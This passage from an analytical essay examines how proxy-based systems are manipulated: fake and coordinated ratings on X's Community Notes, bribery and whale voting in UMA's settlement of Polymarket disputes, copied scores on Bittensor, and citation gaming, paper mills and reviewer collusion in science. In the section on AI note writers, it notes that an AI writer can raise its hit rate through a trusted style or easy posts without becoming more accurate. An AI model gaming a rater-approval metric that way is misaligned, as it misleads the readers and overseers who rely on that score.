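Selvam and colleagues added a check based on ratings that X requests. Most people rate notes they happen to see, but X also asks contributors for ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. The check calculates a second score using only these requested ratings, and X doesn't display the note if that score differs too much from the ordinary one.

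Someone with ten accounts can have all ten rate the same note, but can't make X ask those accounts to rate it. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate a note, getting ten of these solicited ratings would take about a thousand accounts and cost roughly $3,000. The solicited ratings serve as a reference point for the others, much like a teaching assistant's occasional checks in peer grading. They don't need to be more accurate than other ratings, as long as a manipulator can't choose who gives them.

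X introduced the check before the study appeared. The hundredfold increase in cost comes from the researchers' cost model, not from a test of the deployed check. People asked for a rating can still ignore the request, so partisans may answer more often than others. Selvam and colleagues point out that stronger checks can also delay useful notes, which matters because misleading posts get most of their views early.

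### Suppressing helpful notes in simulations

People can hide a note without imitating both sides. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings, which let them compare its decisions with each note's true helpfulness. Their main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings.

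When every simulated rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With more realistic numbers of ratings, it usually missed more than 40%, even though all the raters were honest.

The researchers then added raters who deliberately gave low ratings to helpful notes. When about 12% of raters gave low ratings to every helpful note they rated, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The rater filter removed most of these raters while they were rare. At about 12%, their ratings changed the results that the filter compared everyone's ratings with, so it no longer identified them as poor raters.

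Coordinated raters could also suppress one side's notes while leaving the other side's alone. This took about 20% of raters when people were neither polarised nor inclined to rate mainly one side's notes. In other conditions, 5% to 19% of raters was enough to suppress at least 90% of the targeted helpful notes.

These percentages describe an attempt to control an entire category of notes. At the time of the study, 1.15 million people had rated notes on X, so 5% would be about 58,000 people. The simulated manipulators also knew exactly which notes were helpful, while real manipulators would not. Targeting a single note takes far fewer people, and Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of ratings could push many displayed notes below the threshold.

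Suppose 40 people rate a note, half on each side, and 85% of each side find it helpful. Its score is 0.44. Five Not Helpful ratings from people at +0.5 lower it to 0.37. X sometimes keeps displaying a note until its score falls below 0.39, but this note's score would be too low even for that.

### Observed campaigns

The publication Indicator reported that during the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked together against notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts connected to the Conservative Party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes Not Helpful and repeatedly wrote notes claiming that no correction was necessary, sometimes with identical wording. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

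An unusually high share of the notes on these tweets lost their Helpful status. Indicator calls this possibly the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes, but hasn't identified who was responsible. Some of the group's objections were correct, and some of its efforts failed. The timing and number of the lost statuses suggest that the group made a difference, but other people were rating the same notes, so its exact influence is unknown.

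Other campaigns were more public. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's X posts as not helpful. The note had been visible but lost that status about a day later. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describe an influencer who told followers to rate a note about Hurricane Milton as unhelpful. A surge of negative ratings arrived within an hour, and the note disappeared. The researchers also looked for foreign influence operations and found no strong evidence of effective manipulation.

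These observed campaigns all tried to remove notes, so none of them had to fake agreement between opposing sides. The evidence for faked agreement comes from simulations and calculations using past ratings. Successful faking would be harder to detect, though, because the accounts would look like ordinary people who disagree.

### Notes that disappear after display

Many notes lose their status even without a known campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by verified users or people with many followers. Notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely to disappear.

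Notes received ratings about 39% faster once they became visible. People whose past ratings resembled the note author's became more supportive, while people with opposing records became more negative. This split was largest for notes that later disappeared. Those notes' scores also rose the most when recalculated without the opposing raters.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that a note's disappearance reflects polarised or strategic rating more than the note's quality. Their recalculation shows that opposing raters helped to remove notes. It doesn't show that those raters' objections were unjustified, because excluding people who mostly rate notes negatively would be expected to raise scores either way. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordination.

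Some notes would disappear even if raters behaved as before. Because of regressional Goodhart, notes that have just passed the threshold tend to have had lucky early ratings, and some of their scores fall as more ratings arrive. X collects more ratings before confirming a new Helpful status, which should reduce this effect.

### Agreement and accuracy on divisive topics

Notes that win support from both sides are usually accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's team, cites research by Allen and colleagues, who judged 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. But that figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes X never displays.

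De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 notes on the 2024 US election that had received the most votes. They considered 11 of them accurate, necessary and consistent with X's standards, but only two had been published. The sample is small, and the most-voted notes are likely to be especially controversial. The result still shows how cross-party agreement can be a good reason to trust a displayed note, even though a note hidden for lack of agreement may also be accurate.

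The formula from the earlier example shows why this happens. Suppose 90% of people on one side find an accurate election note helpful, but only 30% on the other side do. With equal numbers on both sides, the note scores 0.23. A note warning about a cryptocurrency scam, with 90% support from both sides, scores 0.49. Only the scam note appears, even though the two may be equally accurate.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds in X's data that notes on some topics win support from both sides more easily than notes on others. Notes about fraud do so easily because people on both sides recognise scams. Words such as "scam" and "giveaway" are typical of published notes with broad support, and political terms are typical of those that lean to one side. Note writers also tend to write for people like themselves, and 71% of the notes studied leaned the same way as their writers.

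The most active raters may make agreement harder to reach. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) find that about 20% of raters provide 80% of all ratings, and that the most active are considerably more polarised than the rest. When the researchers reran the algorithm without some of these raters, a substantially different set of notes appeared. The results are therefore fragile, but the rerun doesn't show which set of notes was more accurate.

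The link between agreement and accuracy could weaken if authors learn to avoid topics on which their notes never appear. Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes reaching Helpful status fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. These trends are consistent with discouraged authors leaving, though other changes at X could also explain them. If those who leave mainly write about divisive subjects, displayed notes could remain accurate while covering fewer of the posts that most need correcting.

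### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose notes, but people still rate them. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have increased the daily number of displayed notes by 86%. In June 2026, X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to appear as everyone else's. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another feature, introduced in February 2026, in which X's chatbot Grok drafts a note that contributors then rate and help revise.

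X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day based on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by the total, leaving out notes with too few ratings for a verdict. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on a similar measure. The limit weights writers by a proxy, and it rewards them for predicting what raters will approve.

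The Community Writer uses predictions of how raters will respond at every stage. One model selects posts that are likely to receive a Helpful note. The system then drafts several notes and keeps those with the best predicted ratings. After submission, another model tracks the incoming ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. Miller and colleagues designed these steps to save raters' time, and the Community Writer produces more than half of all Helpful notes while using 22% of ratings.

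Independent figures also suggest that raters like AI notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026 and finds that 18.0% of AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. On political topics, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. So the AI writers didn't succeed merely by avoiding politics, although they may have chosen easier political posts.

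The comparison between AI and human notes depends on which notes researchers include. In a field test of one AI writer, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 13.1% of its notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. The AI notes arrived later and so received fewer ratings, which lowers their scores.

Neither comparison measures accuracy directly. Raters in the R Street data praised AI notes more often for good sources and for addressing the claim, and criticised them less often for bias. They called the note unnecessary in half of their Not Helpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. Some AI notes were factually correct but missed a joke. Finding better evidence can raise an AI writer's hit rate and make its notes more accurate, but the writer can also raise its hit rate without improving accuracy, by writing in a style that raters trust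 or by choosing posts on which people already agree.

The growth of one AI writer also creates a risk of correlated error. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% have only AI notes. The Community Writer uses versions of Grok, and X users often ask Grok whether a post is true. If raters ask Grok to check a note it wrote, people with opposing viewpoints may approve the same mistake, and the bridging algorithm would count their agreement as evidence of quality.

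## Votes that settle disputed prediction markets

On Polymarket, where people bet cryptocurrency on real events, the voters who settle disputed bets lose money when they disagree with the majority. Similarly, Community Notes raters lose influence if they often disagree with the final verdicts.

A Polymarket trader buys shares in an answer, such as "yes" or "no". Each share pays $1 if its answer wins and nothing if it loses, so each market needs a way to decide what happened. An automatic data feed can settle a question about the price of Bitcoin, but not one about whether two governments have reached an agreement. For questions like the second, Polymarket relies on UMA, a separate system whose token holders vote on disputed answers.

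### From a proposed answer to a vote

Polymarket's documentation describes the process.

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges it, the answer becomes final after about two hours.
2. A challenger posts a bond of the same size, which leads to a second proposal.
3. If someone challenges the second proposal too, a public debate opens in UMA's online chat for 24 to 48 hours.
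4. UMA's token holders vote over about 48 hours.

To vote, people must stake (lock up) their tokens, and their influence is proportional to their stake. They submit concealed votes on the first day and reveal them on the second. According to UMA's documentation, an answer needs at least 65% of the staked tokens to win. Anyone who voted for another answer, or didn't vote, loses some of their stake to those who voted for the winner. OpenZeppelin (2022), a security firm that audited the code, says UMA added these transfers to encourage people to vote and to vote correctly.

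Voters are meant to judge what happened under the market's written rules, but the proxy for judging well is agreement with other voters. Penalties on minority voters go to the majority as tokens, which give the majority more weight in later disputes. People can also buy weight, whether or not they have ever judged a dispute well.

Few questions are disputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counts 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. Many challenges are routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, find that more than half arose because someone proposed an answer before the specified time.

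### Voting "yes" while believing "no"

Suppose a voter gains $10 for siding with the majority and loses $10 otherwise. The voter is 90% sure that the correct answer is "no", but thinks "yes" has an 80% chance of winning. Voting "no" has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 − 0.8 × $10 = −$6, and voting "yes" has an expected value of +$6. The voter's own belief about the correct answer doesn't affect either value, as with forecasters paid to predict another team. Abstaining doesn't help, because UMA penalises people who don't vote.

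This incentive does no harm when the facts are obvious, because a voter who is sure of the answer can expect everyone else to be sure too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, calls the truth a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. But a voter can believe one answer and expect others to choose another when the market's wording is ambiguous or a large token holder is known to favour one side.

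The survey reports that in October 2025 the five largest wallets in UMA controlled 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest controlled more than 65%. Voting together, those 13 could therefore decide any dispute, and the top five could stop any answer from reaching the threshold. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that low participation can also leave outcomes to a small group.

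UMA hides votes so that people can't copy each other or coordinate on a wrong answer. But a large token holder can still announce a position during the debate. Voters can also prove afterwards how they voted, so the parties to a private deal can check that it was kept.

Some voters may also have bets on the outcome. Someone who buys 20,000 "yes" shares at 5 cents each pays $1,000 and receives $20,000 if "yes" wins, so a $10 penalty hardly matters. Liu and colleagues point out that shares in the wrong answer are cheapest once the truth is clear, which is when a manipulator would want to buy them.

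UMA deters corrupt votes mainly through the price of its token. Voters must wait a week to withdraw their stake, and UMA expects the price to fall sharply during that week if they corrupt a result. If attackers held $30 million in tokens, a 10% fall would cost them $3 million, enough to deter an attack that would earn $1 million, but a 2% fall would cost them only $600,000. Liu and colleagues object that this loss has no fixed relation to what the attackers could gain from a particular market.

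In a dataset of 3,029 challenged markets, the possible gain exceeded the value of the stake needed to control the vote in 24. This may overstate the danger, because the possible gain is measured as the total value of outstanding bets, and one attacker is unlikely to hold all the winning shares. But attackers who control the vote keep their tokens and lose only as much as the tokens fall in price, so an attack could also pay in smaller markets.

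### A bribe that may never be paid

An attacker might not need any tokens. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains why in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), crediting the idea to Andrew Miller. For example, voters might receive $10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. If the true answer is "no", the attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes "yes", payable only if "no" wins.

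| | "No" wins | "Yes" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for voting "no" | $10 | $0 |
| Payment for voting "yes" | $11 | $10 |

Voting "yes" pays more in both cases. If all the voters therefore vote "yes", that outcome wins and the attacker owes nothing. Even voters who are certain that the bribe will fail do better by accepting it, because the attacker bears the loss if it does.

The attacker must convince voters that it can pay, and might have to pay if many of them stay honest. That risk is small in this example, because with 1,000 equal voters and a simple majority rule, a failed attempt costs at most 499 × $11 = $5,489. UMA's penalties raise the required promise somewhat. If voters also lose $10 for being in the minority, the promise has to exceed $20.

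One of several defences Buterin considers is to let voters in the next round decide who deserved a reward in this one, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later round as well. But if the attacker actually pays everyone in one distant round, voters in the round before it have a reason to cooperate with the attacker, and so do those in every earlier round.

A simpler defence, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, requires large deposits and puts more of them at risk when the vote is closer. If minority voters in a nearly even vote lose a $1,000 deposit, the promised payment must exceed $1,010. The attack still works in theory, but only for someone who can show that they have far more money.

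Voters could also try to exploit the attacker by having 51% vote "no" and 49% vote "yes". "No" would win, and the attacker would have to pay the "yes" voters. But each "yes" voter would earn more than each "no" voter, so everybody would want to vote "yes", and "yes" would win.

The argument assumes that voters care only about these payments. Buterin notes that Bitcoin mining has the same theoretical weakness and has survived, perhaps because enough people act honestly that attackers cannot be sure of succeeding. In a follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), he adds that an attack on many such systems costs nothing if the attacker is large enough to succeed.

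### The Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. It had about $7 million in trading. According to news reports, a deal was being prepared, but nobody had signed one. Someone proposed "yes", others challenged it, and UMA's voters made "yes" the final answer.

*Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* focuses on the account BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and voted "yes". According to The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon*, which looks back at the case, one actor with roughly 25% of the voting power allegedly forced the result. Polymarket reportedly called this an "unprecedented" governance attack. Yet the company also defended UMA's voting process, according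 to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025). UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack.

Liu and colleagues treat the result as plainly wrong, because public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed. The strongest argument for an honest mistake is that the question used the word "agrees", and some voters may have thought reported progress was enough. But the deadline hadn't passed, so they didn't need to settle the question yet.

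A wrong result doesn't show how it came about, though. A holder with 25% of the votes can't reach 65% alone. If both figures are shares of the same total, "yes" also needed 53% of everyone else's stake (40 of the remaining 75 percentage points). Those votes could have come from the holder's hidden accounts, from allies, or from people who thought "yes" was right. They could also have come from voters who thought "no" was right but expected the large holder to win, like the voter in the $10 example.

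The profits are also inconclusive. The biggest winner made about $55,000 and the biggest loser lost about $73,000, which seems small for an attack by someone with so many tokens, but one person can spread their bets over several accounts.

### Zelensky's suit

A larger dispute began after Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, attended a NATO summit on 24 June 2025 in a black blazer, collared shirt and matching trousers. Polymarket traders had bet on whether he would wear a suit before July. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* reports that most media outlets covering the event called the outfit a suit. Supporters of "yes" argued that, under the market's rules, the outcome depended on media reports, not on voters' opinions of the clothes.

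Supporters of "no" pointed out that the jacket was unusual and that Zelensky wore no tie. UMA had also ruled in an earlier market that a similar outfit he wore in May wasn't a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the June outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

The first proposed answer was "yes", but after nine days and several challenges the final answer was "no". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts total trading at $242 million, more than 57% of it in the last six days. By then everyone had seen what Zelensky wore in June, so traders were in effect betting on the vote.

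Some users accused large token holders of manipulating the result to win their own bets. The ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, around 30% of the usual turnout, and all of UMA's tokens were worth only $95 million. Comparing that value with the $242 million in trading volume exaggerates the incentive to manipulate the vote, because volume counts a share each time it changes hands. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion and that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules because a manipulated system would make their tokens worthless. Polymarket didn't respond to either outlet.

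The May ruling could have produced the same result without any collusion. A voter who believed the outfit was a suit could have voted "no" to avoid a penalty, expecting others to follow that ruling. Another might have sincerely voted "no" for consistency, since some traders had probably relied on the ruling. Researchers can't tell these motives from manipulation by looking at the vote totals. They could check whether large voters tend to side with their own bets across many disputes, but as Nechepurenko notes, a public account address doesn't identify its owner.

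### Rule changes and newer disputes

By August 2025, a backlash from users was growing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025). A newer version of UMA's system lets the operator restrict who may propose answers. That could reduce premature proposals, the most common cause of challenges, but it doesn't change what voters are paid for.

Polymarket can also clarify a market's rules after trading has begun. Nechepurenko finds 1,549 such clarifications. About 83% of those that could be matched to a specific request for an answer came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. A clarification gives voters a common interpretation, so they don't need to guess each other's views to reach one. It can also change the value of bets people made under the old wording, and it gives the company more influence over the result.

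Disputes over wording continued in 2026. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a disagreement in June over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. In another market, traders disagreed about a Bitcoin sale by the company Strategy that took place before the deadline but became public afterwards. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated.

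A market on activity in wallets linked to Bitcoin's anonymous creator went to final review in early December after people challenged two proposed "yes" answers, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stakes of voters who had backed the wrong answer. The voter who is 90% sure of "no" would then have to consider what the reviewer will find. Suppose the voter trusts the reviewer to find the truth. If a review decides who gains or loses the $10, "no" becomes the better vote once the chance of a review exceeds 43%. If the gain and loss after a review are $100, a 7% chance is enough.

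The proposal would also pay people to check the evidence. Liu and colleagues estimate that if a check costs a voter $1 on average, for about five minutes' work, $120 or less would attract enough voters for 99% of the markets that the available stake can secure. That is well below the usual $750 bond. But they acknowledge that penalties for wrong votes make sense only if there is a clear right answer. For disputes over what counts as a suit or a "permanent" peace, they recommend wording the market's question more clearly before a dispute starts.

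### Random juries and copied scores

Kleros, another system for settling disputes, uses juries instead of a vote of all token holders. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a related system, explains that Kleros selects jurors at random, with chances proportional to their stakes. Jurors vote in secret, and those who match the verdict earn fees plus the stakes of those who don't. Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one juror.

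This reduces the power of a large minority holder. Someone with 25% of the stake has about a 16% chance of holding most of the seats on a jury of three. That chance falls to 7% after one appeal, when the jury has seven seats, and to 2% after a second, when it has 15. But for someone with 60% of the stake, the chance rises from 65% to 79% over the same two appeals. Kleros's last defence against a majority holder is a fork, in which the token splits into two versions and users choose which to use. Kleros still pays jurors for agreeing with each other, so when a question is ambiguous, they have the same reason to predict the verdict instead of judging the case.

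Bittensor is a network that pays people for supplying AI services. Participants called validators score the suppliers' work, and earn more when their scores are close to the consensus, which gives more weight to validators with larger stakes. The scores were public, so some validators copied the latest consensus without testing anything. Copying could earn more than honest work, because an independent test has random error that moves its score away from the consensus.

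Bittensor's developers responded by hiding new scores temporarily, so copiers had only old ones to use. This discourages copying only if the suppliers' quality changes before the scores become public, because otherwise the old scores are almost as good as the new ones. UMA's voters usually face new questions, so they have fewer old answers to copy, but they did have one in the May ruling on Zelensky's clothes.

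## Citation counts and peer review as measures of scientific standing

Scientists gain influence when other scientists cite them. A hiring committee with 200 applicants can't read all their work, so it may look at their citation counts. Citations work as a proxy-based weight, because people with high counts are more likely to get jobs and grants, and busy readers are more likely to start with their papers. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed faculty at highly ranked universities and confirmed that evaluators widely use Google Scholar, a free search engine that displays researchers' citation counts. The counts are meant to identify good research, but a citation shows only that someone mentioned a paper, perhaps to criticise it.

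### How the measures work

A researcher's *h-index* is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose papers have 50, 18, 7, 5 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4. If the top paper had 5,000 citations instead of 50, the h-index would still be 4, so one success can't inflate it. But a researcher whose only paper was revolutionary would have an h-index of 1.

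A journal's *impact factor* for 2025 is the number of citations in 2025 to anything it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of "citable items", mainly research articles and reviews, from those two years. A journal with 100 such items and 300 citations has an impact factor of 3. One more article with 300 citations would almost double it. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) explains that Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher developed the measure to help choose journals for a new citation index. Evaluators have since used it to judge individual articles and institutions.

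*Eigenfactor* weights each citation by the standing of the citing journal, using the same kind of calculation as EigenTrust. It divides each journal's influence among the journals it cites, so a journal with longer reference lists doesn't get more total weight, and it ignores journals' citations to themselves. Clarivate, the company that publishes impact factors, added a version of Eigenfactor to its journal reports in 2015.

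### The h-index and scientific awards

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, tested whether the h-index still identifies the scientists their colleagues honour. They took 1,000 of the most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and traced 1,848 awards to them, including Nobel Prizes and memberships of national academies. For each year, they compared the researchers' ranking by h-index with their ranking by number of awards.

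In physics, Kendall's tau between the two rankings stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.34 means that the rankings put 67% of pairs of scientists in the same order, and a tau of zero means that they do so for 50%, the level expected by chance. Physics was an extreme case, but the average across all fields and both of the study's citation databases also fell.

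| Comparison | h-index | Fractional h-index |
|---|---|---|
| With awards received by 1989 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| With awards received by 2019 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 2004 score with awards received by 2009 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2014 score with awards received by 2019 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The *fractional h-index*, or h-frac, divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the h-index as usual. It helps because author lists have grown. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, mostly because large collaborations list every member on every paper.

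If a paper with 100 authors has 1,000 citations, full counting credits each author with all 1,000, so the paper adds 100,000 citations to their combined records. Fractional counting credits each author with 10. One paper can raise an h-index by at most one, so the difference matters most when the group publishes often. If the same 100 people write 50 such papers, each has an h-index of 50 but an h-frac, the h-index calculated from fractional counts, of 10. Someone who has written 20 papers alone, with 25 citations each, scores 20 on both measures. The solo author ranks below all 100 collaborators on the h-index and above them on h-frac, although each person has 500 citations under fractional counting.

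Very large collaborations don't explain the whole decline. When Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, the h-index still lost much of its correlation with awards. They attribute the trend to a wider change in authorship. This trend is drift, since a physicist who joins a collaboration and follows its authorship rules isn't trying to raise a score.

Despite the result for physics, the h-index may still be useful for physicists in general. Everyone in the sample was already highly cited, and a proxy usually distinguishes less well within such a narrow group. Awards are also a proxy, since committees may reward fame or even citation counts, but without some outside measure nobody would have noticed the decline. A discussant of Varin, Cattelan and Firth's *Statistical modelling of citation exchange between statistics journals* argued that once people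 publish to suit a metric, its link with quality will weaken without anyone noticing, because there is no other practical way to assess quality.

*Fair ranking of researchers and research teams* finds that fractional or authorship-weighted counting lowers the h-index of selected astronomers and astrophysicists by 20% to 80%. Fractional counting would discourage adding an undeserving third author to a two-author paper, since each original author's share would fall from a half to a third, but it would also reward leaving out a deserving third author, since the other two would each get a half instead of a third. Koltun and Hafner tested h-frac when hardly anyone was judging researchers by it, so its correlation with awards might fall once careers depended on it.

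### More papers and longer author lists

Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, looked for signs of Goodhart's law in data on more than 120 million papers. The number of papers published per year rose from about 174,000 in 1950 to over 7 million in 2014. Average length fell from 14.4 pages to 8.4. Researchers who started publishing in 1950 averaged 1.55 papers in their first ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who started in 2000.

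Longer author lists can produce such an increase without any extra research. If four people each write one paper and put all four names on every paper, each is credited with four papers instead of one. Citation counts inflate too, because papers cite more sources than they used to. In the same data, papers with longer reference lists also tended to receive more citations, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

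Fire and Guestrin conclude that these measures have become targets in Goodhart's sense. The trends fit that explanation, but we can't infer anyone's motives from them. Electronic publishing has also made it easier to find and cite other work, and many problems now require larger teams. The share of papers that cite earlier work by one of their own authors rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014, but a paper with five authors has more earlier work to cite than a paper with one. Uniform inflation would leave the ranking unchanged, as would extra effort that everyone makes equally, but the ranking becomes less accurate when habits change faster in some fields or teams than in others.

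### Journals that cite themselves and each other

A journal can raise its impact factor by citing its own recent articles many times. Journals can also cite each other heavily, which Clarivate calls citation stacking and which is informally called a "citation cartel" (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018). Clarivate withholds impact factors when either practice seriously distorts a journal's rank.

Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 20 journals, 16 for self-citation and four for stacking. In the most extreme case of self-citation, a journal supplied 92% of the citations behind its own impact factor. In one of the stacking cases, *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations behind the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*. 83% of its citations to that journal were to articles from the two years used to calculate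 the impact factor, while citations from ordinary scholarly interest would probably have been spread over more years.

Clarivate's lists of suppressed journals are a poor guide to how common manipulation is. Clarivate suppressed 33 journals for self-citation in 2020, three in 2022, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Delgado (2026) put the latest number at eight out of 22,643 in *Sesión D5*, a Clarivate training presentation from July. Retraction Watch (2024), a news site that covers scientific misconduct, attributes part of the 2024 increase to the addition of 7,200 journals to the reports. A Clarivate spokesperson told the site that the company doesn't presume a motive or accuse suppressed journals of wrongdoing. In a small field, a few journals may publish most of the relevant work and naturally cite each other. The Scholarly Kitchen argued in 2018 that the suppression of three economic history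 journals revealed more about Clarivate's methods than about manipulation.

Journals sometimes require citations in writing. Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026) describes a group of surgery journals that told authors to cite reporting guidelines, several of them written by the journals' founding editor. Three of these guideline papers, published in the *International Journal of Surgery*, received 1,185 citations in 2022. They accounted for 3.4 points of the journal's 15.3 impact factor. The world's top-ranked surgery journal had an impact factor of 16.9.

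The requirement is well documented, but it doesn't account for all 1,185 citations, because some authors would have cited the guidelines anyway. The editor didn't respond to the site's questions. A specialist in research rigour told the site that broad citation requirements can be reasonable, since rankings could exclude the resulting citations. According to Retraction Watch (2026), Clarivate paused its coverage of new articles from the journals a week after the investigation, and the publisher later dropped some of the requirements. A reader suggested using the median number of citations per article instead of the mean. With the median, three papers among roughly 350 would have made almost no difference.

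### Citations and papers for sale

Ibrahim and colleagues showed that people can buy citations. While studying about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles, they found a service selling citations and bought 50 while posing as a fictional author. One purchase isn't enough to estimate the size of the market.

Paper mills sell articles, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* notes that mills often cite their own products, so a fake paper can also raise the citation counts of earlier customers. The study also reports that Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals after buying the publisher Hindawi.

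Some editors seem to help authors game peer review. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, examined 276,956 articles in PLOS ONE, which names the editor who handled each one. They flagged 45 editors, mostly because unusually many of the articles these editors accepted were later retracted or publicly criticized. The 45 made up 0.25% of all editors and handled 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the 702 that the journal retracted. About 6% of the articles they handled were retracted, compared with less than 0.2% of the rest. Part of this gap exists because retractions were one of the reasons for flagging editors. But more than half of the 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted, and members of one closely connected group sent most of their own submissions to each other.

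The number of mill papers is much less certain. Richardson and colleagues collected 32,786 suspected ones from experts' lists. The cancer study cites an estimate of more than 400,000 over 20 years. *Beyond genuine collaboration* reports estimates of 3% to 15% of the biomedical literature, based on software that looks for suspicious text. Such software can wrongly implicate many honest authors. If 5% of papers come from mills, and a program flags 90% of those and 5% of genuine papers, slightly more than half of the flagged papers are genuine.

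Richardson (2025) reports that the number of suspected paper-mill papers has been doubling every 1.5 years, but warns that the collection is uneven across fields and years and that "paper mill" has no standard definition. Better detection may account for some of the growth.

Language models have made fake papers easier to produce. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, an opinion article, describes paper mills that run standard analyses on public databases and have AI write the text around the results. It cites estimates of hundreds of thousands of fake publications a year, which are hard to reconcile with the figure of 400,000 in 20 years and don't count machine-written papers specifically. Machine-written text is also weak evidence of fraud, because honest researchers use AI to write up real results. Made-up references are a clearer warning sign, and a May 2026 news roundup from Retraction Watch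 (2026) included a ban by the preprint server arXiv over them. A made-up reference raises nobody's citation count, but a generated paper can also cite any number of real papers.

Clarivate has responded by changing both the data and the selection of people. Since 2025 it has ignored citations to and from retracted papers when it calculates impact factors. This rule can't help until someone retracts the paper, and Retraction Watch (2025) reports that excluding citations to retracted papers affected only 1% of journals that year. For its annual list of highly cited researchers, Clarivate also screens for extreme output, excessive self-citation and unusual citation patterns (王 and 宛, 2026, *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布！*). The November 2026 list has 6,802 people.

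### Collusion among reviewers

Citations accumulate after publication, but reviewers help decide what is published. Large machine-learning conferences receive thousands of submissions and ask reviewers to "bid" for the ones they would like to read. Bidding helps match papers with experts, but it also lets a group of authors form what reviewers call a collusion ring, in which they bid for each other's papers and recommend them all for acceptance.

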